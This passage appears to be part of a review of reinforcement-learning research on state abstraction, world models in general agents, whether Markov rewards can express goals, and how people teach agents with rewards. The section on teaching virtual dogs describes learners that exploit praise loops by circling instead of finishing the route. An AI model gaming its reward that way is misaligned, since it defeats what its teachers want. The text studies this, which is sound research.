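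The team also tested DOORMAX on the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall, using a program that picked out objects by colour. DOORMAX learned the screen in a single run of 494 actions and could then cross it in 94, the fewest possible.

They also proved a KWIK bound. For seven digits, two types of effect and one possible effect per action, DOORMAX needs to see at most 19 unpredicted changes for each action and attribute. This doesn't count attempts where nothing happens, which can be far more numerous in the worst case. DOORMAX also works only in deterministic worlds, where an action in a given state always has the same result. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) later extended the approach to a broader range of tasks, with an agent that could reuse what it had learned in new Taxi and Sokoban (box-pushing) tasks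 without further training.

Thomas Walsh's relational models use rules with variables, such as "the robot can lift any block X if nothing is on top of X". One such rule covers any number of blocks. Diuk's representation gives up some of this expressive power to make learning easier. Relational languages still need abstraction. Walsh and colleagues point out that relational versions of Q-learning and planning also merge states with equal values, to keep their descriptions from becoming unmanageably large.

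### Merging states that are only similar

Two states rarely have exactly the same values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), an updated version of a 2016 conference paper, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman generated random MDPs with 100 states and found no two states that an exact rule could merge. They therefore relaxed the rule, and their main version merges two states if their optimal Q values differ by at most ε for every action.

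The cost of this has a limit. An estimate of Q in the abstract MDP is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the action that looks best is worse than the true best by at most twice that. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted mistakes gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The total loss from any state s is therefore

V\*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²,

where V^φ is the value of following the abstract policy in the original MDP.

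With γ at 0.9, the bound is 200ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 10. Merging states whose values differ by up to 0.01 therefore lowers the policy's value by at most 2 out of a possible 10. At ε = 0.05 the bound reaches 10, so it no longer rules out any possible loss.

Results in practice were much better than the bound guaranteed. In the Taxi experiments γ was 0.95, so the maximum value was 20, and at ε = 0.02 the bound allowed a loss of 16. The agent lost nothing for ε between 0.02 and 0.025, even though the abstraction had already removed some states. Above 0.025 its performance collapsed, because a taxi that can't distinguish the details it needs never delivers the passenger and earns nothing. In the random MDPs, which have many good policies, performance declined smoothly.

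Abel and colleagues argued that approximate rules suit an agent that has not yet solved its problem, because it can compare states using rough knowledge. Their evidence for this is weaker, because in the experiments they solved every MDP before merging states. They did prove a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, which doesn't require a solution. But with 100 states and γ at 0.9, the bound is about 180,000ε, so it guarantees something only if ε is below 0.00006.

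Approximate merging also depends on the order in which the agent considers states. With ε at 0.01, a state worth 0.01 could merge with a state worth 0 or a state worth 0.02, but those two could not merge with each other. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Abel and others, introduced "transitive" rules, which avoid this problem and let a computer find the best grouping efficiently. It also introduced abstractions that hold, with high probability, across a range of tasks.

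Agents can simplify their actions as well as their states. An option is an abstract action, a small policy that the agent follows until a stopping condition is met, such as "go right until you reach a charger". Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, worked out which combinations of options and state groups still allow near-optimal behaviour. They tied each option to one group, so that the option starts in a state of that group and runs until the agent leaves the group. Their guarantee requires every group to have an option that is close to the best available from every state in it. For the corridor robot, we could merge squares 2 and 3 into one "hallway" and keep only the option of going right, and the robot would lose nothing. If we kept only the option of going left, the robot would always end up at the weak charger.

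In the talk *Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel reported that choosing the set of options that minimizes planning time is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, but that an efficient algorithm can find an approximate answer.

Lucas Lehnert, working with Littman and the neuroscientist Michael Frank, looked for groupings of states that remain useful when the task changes. A reward-predictive representation merges two states only if every sequence of actions would produce the same expected reward at each step from both. Suppose one room gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 a step later. With γ at 0.9, both rooms have a value of 0.9, so a rule based on optimal values could merge them. A reward-predictive representation keeps them apart, and the robot can still use it if a new task doubles the delayed reward. The robot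 keeps the grouping but has to learn the new rewards and transitions between groups. The grouping fails if the new task depends on something it dropped, such as a reward for reaching the charger while the lamp is red.

### What people leave out when they plan

Mark Ho and David Abel applied the same question to human planning, in a study with Littman and others that appeared in *Nature* in 2022. Standard accounts assume that a person has a complete, fixed picture of a task and uses shortcuts to plan within it. Ho and Abel (2021), in the preprint *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people also choose what to put in the picture. They called this "value-guided construal". A construal c is a simplified version of the task, and its worth is

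U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the plan a person would make using c, U is how well that plan works in the real task, and C is the cost of keeping c in mind.

Suppose someone planning a route through a maze loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle they keep in mind. Overlooking an obstacle on the direct route would mean a four-step detour, so keeping it in mind saves 4 − 1 = 3 points. Keeping in mind an obstacle in a far corner only loses a point.

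In the experiments, people moved through mazes on a screen and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Other versions tested their memory of the obstacles or hid each one until they pointed at it with the mouse. People noticed and remembered the obstacles the model included more than those it left out. This supports the idea that people drop details according to how useful they are for planning, though a maze with a few visible obstacles is much easier to simplify than most daily tasks.

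The model also doesn't explain how people find a good construal. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible sets to include, and comparing a plan for each would take far more effort than planning once with all seven. In the model that Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) proposed in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, a person starts with very few objects in mind, imagines what will happen, looks along the imagined path, and adds an object only when it seems likely to matter. This model makes good predictions while storing only a small share of the objects, so finding a good construal need not require searching through every possible one.

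### What a general agent cannot leave out

An agent with one task can ignore many details of the world. After moving to Google DeepMind, Abel studied agents that must perform well on many tasks. In *General agents contain world models* (originally titled "General agents need world models"), Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the choices of a sufficiently general agent reveal how its environment works. They define a "world model" as an estimate of every transition probability.

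The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and follows a deterministic policy. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as "reach square 3, then go left", and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

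An observer can then work out the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a rightward move works with probability 0.8. The observer gives the agent a choice between two goals: go left first and then have at most k of ten rightward moves work, or go right first and have more than k work. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 7 and on "at most k" from k = 8, which puts the probability near 0.8. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

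√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for this move is at most 0.06. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. So even a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare events. The team also proved that an agent that is good only at goals one step ahead need not have a world model.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model improved as the agents managed longer goals.

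This is consistent with the work on abstraction, because the theorem's goals can refer to any state. One of Abel's 2016 test problems was a grid of ten rows and four columns where the agent earns a reward only at the top. All the states in a row have the same value, so the agent can merge the columns and reduce 40 states to ten without earning less reward. But if someone could also ask it to reach the third column, it would need to tell the columns apart. An agent can ignore details that make no difference to any goal it may receive, and there are fewer such details when the range of goals is wider.

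Richens and colleagues concluded that any general agent must learn a world model, and suggested that safety researchers could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check plans. They stressed that the theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent plans with it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate an agent's surroundings. That goes a little further than the proof, which doesn't show that adding a separate model helps an agent that already contains one.

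*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the theorem originally required.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) objected to requiring competence at every goal. They proved that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent that looks only at the current state and the goal will fail the test at some sufficiently long goal. The original theorem still holds for a fixed n but is of little use for an agent that is excellent at some things and hopeless at others. An agent shopping on a website has to understand the login and checkout steps, but it can be completely wrong about pages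 it never needs.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. For the 0.8 move, with n and δ as before, they bound the error at about 0.03, half the original bound. However, their procedure compares its result with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. Suppose the strong charger is at the right end of some corridors and at the left end of others, and the middle squares look identical. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both kinds of corridor must remember something that distinguishes them by the time it reaches a square where the best move differs. If two corridors differ only in ways that never change the best action, such as how often the wheels slip, the agent can treat them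 as the same.

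## Can rewards express what people want, and how do people teach with them?

The best action in a state depends on the rewards, and in most of the work so far somebody had already chosen them. Researchers usually justify this with the "reward hypothesis", which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is true, a person who wants a robot to do something only has to find the right rewards. Littman gave an online lecture on the hypothesis in 2017 and later joined David Abel, Mark Ho and four others to check whether the right rewards always exist.

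### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must turn it into rewards for a learner, Bob. The rewards have to come from a Markov reward function, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Alice can describe her task in one of three ways:

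- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than every other policy
- an ordering of policies, for example with some great, some good and some to avoid
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, so that Alice can also say how Bob should reach a goal.

The team proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

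Their main example has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it either plays music or stays quiet. The owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. If M stands for music and Q for quiet, the acceptable policies are MQ (music in the first room, quiet in the second) and QM. The unacceptable ones are MM and QQ.

A Markov reward function assigns one number to each choice in each room. The value of a policy is its reward in the first room plus γ times its reward in the second, divided by 1 − γ² because the visits repeat. It follows that

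V(MQ) + V(QM) = V(MM) + V(QQ),

since both sides add up the same four rewards. If MQ and QM are both optimal, with value v, the left side is 2v. MM and QQ must then also add up to 2v, and neither can be worth more than v, so they are optimal too. Alice could ask for less and let the two acceptable policies differ in value, as long as both beat the other two. But that fails as well, because two smaller numbers can't have the same sum as two larger ones.

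Abel and colleagues give another example, a grid where the robot may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. They also point out a less interesting kind of failure, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state Bob never reaches.

To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different. But people don't choose their tasks at random, so we can't infer much from this about how often a real designer would have this problem.

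### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

The same paper gives an efficient procedure for designing rewards. In a known environment, we can calculate how often a policy will take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. "This policy is better than that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard method, can solve a large number of these at once. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure is:

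1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least ε.
3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is above zero, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward function expresses the task.

In the music example, the fringe consists of MM and QQ. If each is worth at most v − ε, together they are worth at most 2v − 2ε. But they have to add up to 2v, so ε can't be positive, and the procedure reports no solution.

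Checking the fringe is enough because we can improve any unacceptable policy one state at a time until it is optimal. It must pass through the fringe along the way, so the original policy can't be better than the fringe policy it becomes. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million policies, but a single acceptable policy has a fringe of only 30.

The procedure takes polynomial time if the rewards can be any numbers, but the problem becomes NP-hard if Alice can use only a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1. She also has to know the environment. The team proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Finally, she must be able to say which policies are acceptable, and in a hard problem that may take most of the effort.

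### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper that Abel co-wrote, asked what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, instead of between policies. They proved that a Markov reward function can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

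- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ, which can depend on the step but can't be negative.

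The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. They guarantee that a suitable reward exists if it can depend on the whole history. With the fifth axiom, the reward doesn't have to depend on the past.

Under the fifth axiom, a first step can weaken a preference about what comes next but can't reverse it. The preferences of the music robot's owner break this axiom, because the owner prefers quiet in the second room after music in the first, and music after quiet. One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. If the state records what the robot did in the previous room, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite expresses the task.

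A goal with a safety limit can be harder to fix. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible, as long as its average safety score doesn't fall below zero. It has three plans:

| Plan | Profit | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Suppose a coin flip decides whether it must follow plan C instead of its choice. Choosing A then gives an average profit of 0.5. Choosing B gives an average profit of 1 and an average safety score of zero, which meets the limit, so the company now prefers B. This violates independence, so no single reward can express the goal, even one that depends on the whole history.

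Using several rewards at once is more flexible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. The robot's owner could count music and quiet separately and ask for some of each. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this flexibility means giving up at least one of the axioms.

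Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether a goal should always satisfy the axioms. Completeness requires a designer to rank happiness against justice or be indifferent between them, but some philosophers think such values can't be compared. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk that seem reasonable. The three don't reject the reward hypothesis, and they admit that "dogma" is an unfair name for it. They want designers to know what they give up by writing a reward, and to consider alternatives such as constraints and logical goals.

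They would drop the other two dogmas entirely. One is the field's habit of modelling environments in detail (they cite Diuk's object-oriented MDP, among others) while having no standard model of an agent. The other is the view that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. They prefer to see learning as continual adaptation, and ask whether sample complexity, the measure behind the PAC-MDP results, would still apply. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that they propose adaptation without drawing on the long history of evolutionary algorithms, which could give the idea more substance.

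### Praise as a message

Even when a suitable reward exists, a person teaching an agent may not provide it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to walk up two tiles and then right two tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, and avoid the garden that covered the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 separate moves by different dogs and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1).

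Suppose a teacher gives a dog 0.5 for every correct move and −0.5 for every wrong one. The dog could go up, up and right along the path, then down through the garden and left to where it started. It earns praise for four of these moves, including leaving the garden, and a scolding for two, so it gains one point each time it goes round. A dog that wants as much praise as possible, and cares enough about the future, may keep circling and never go into the house.

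People's actual feedback had the same flaw, and this loop earned an average of 1.20 points. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalysed the data and found that 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that a dog could exploit. The teachers seemed to understand how a dog would weigh the feedback, since 35 of them said that it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. About 15 people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. About 16 others praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house.

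Ho and colleagues concluded that people use feedback to tell the learner whether an action was right, and expect the learner to work out what they want. This doesn't seem to depend on the kind of feedback. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created loops when they could use only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did when they could use only words.

The evidence is more mixed when people train one dog over time. In an experiment with 37 people, the dog improved over several virtual days and then walked the loop on the eighth, and 24 people still gave the loop a positive total. But when another 41 people first saw seven days of perfect behaviour, the average total for the loop was only 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. People had gradually reduced their praise but didn't stop giving it.

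The strongest test used learners that responded to feedback. Across three versions of the experiment, 540 people each taught one virtual dog or child for ten virtual days. Some learners maximized the feedback, and others treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much better at teaching the second kind to finish the route. The learners best at maximizing feedback tended to be the hardest to teach. People also didn't praise moves along the path any less when a learner was exploiting that praise.

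A simulated teacher that gave a large reward only at the house, and punished dogs for entering the garden or walking backwards, succeeded with every type of learner. The human teachers didn't do this, but they were online volunteers with a very simple task, so experienced animal trainers might do better.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) later studied punishment in the same way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, they found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

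### COACH

If feedback is a comment on behaviour, a learner needs to know what the person is comparing that behaviour with. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that the comparison depends on what the learner has been doing as well as on what the person wants. Earlier methods assumed that people always compared behaviour with what they wanted.

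They told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing green tiles. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On average, participants rewarded the first step of that route only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave it an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

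A standard quantity called the advantage fits this pattern:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

An action's advantage, Q − V, measures how much better it is than what the learner would usually do in that state. Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 0, and the middle action has an advantage of about 0.5. If it nearly always takes the best action, V is about 1, and the middle action's advantage is about −0.5. The best action's advantage is then close to zero, which would explain why trainers praise less as a learner improves.

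Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f directly to adjust the policy:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a).

Here θ is the list of numbers that determine the policy, and π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback less likely. Dividing by π(s,a) stops common actions from having more influence just because the learner takes them often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. A real trainer can only estimate the learner's policy by watching it, so the guarantee is at best approximate in practice.

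The team tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Because people take time to react, the algorithm applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, less strongly, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. To teach one of these behaviours, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave +4, which reinforced a longer stretch of past actions. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

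TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as an example of the correct reward, learned only the three simpler behaviours, and praise could even make it perform worse. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it started moving after the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was smaller than the earlier series of rewards, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying was. With COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

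This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew how to use the strategies that COACH supports, and the team had designed the image features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version, Deep COACH, which learns from raw images in the game Minecraft.

### Teaching by example

People also teach by demonstrating. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models how people demonstrate a task when they want to teach it and not just get it done. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a door, and one also leads towards a window. Someone who only wants to reach the door can take either, but someone showing another person where to go should avoid the route towards the window, because it leaves the goal unclear. In two experiments, people changed their behaviour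 when they were teaching, as the model predicted.

Monica Babeș-Vroman wrote a thesis on the learner's side of this problem, working out from someone's behaviour what reward they are trying to maximize (inverse reinforcement learning). Babeș-Vroman also wrote a 2015 paper with MacGlashan, Littman and others on translating English commands into reward functions. Guan Wang, who wrote a thesis on learning from language and feedback, co-wrote the conference version of the COACH paper.

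### Mistakes about rare events

All these methods rely on people knowing what is good and what is likely to happen. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), including Abel, argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that some disasters happen because people are wrong about both. A "black swan" is a rare event with very serious consequences, usually explained as the result of an unpredictable change in the world. The paper describes black swans that can occur even in a world whose rules never change, because people think an unlikely event is impossible and think its outcome is better than it is.

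The argument builds on research into how people misjudge risk. Most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, even though the expected loss is only 10. Lee and colleagues proved that such distortions don't change the best choice in a one-step decision where each action has a fixed reward, because the rewards stay in the same order. With three states and two steps, wrong probabilities alone can make a different policy look best.

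They conclude that machine-learning systems will remain vulnerable to these events however large or capable they become, and hope that their definitions will lead to algorithms that correct people's misperceptions. Such corrections would matter for reward design too, since a designer who thinks an accident is impossible has no reason to penalize it. Their real-world evidence is weaker than the mathematics. They attribute the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers to a change in investors' perceptions over 72 hours while the bank's condition stayed the same, but a change in perception is hard to separate from new information.
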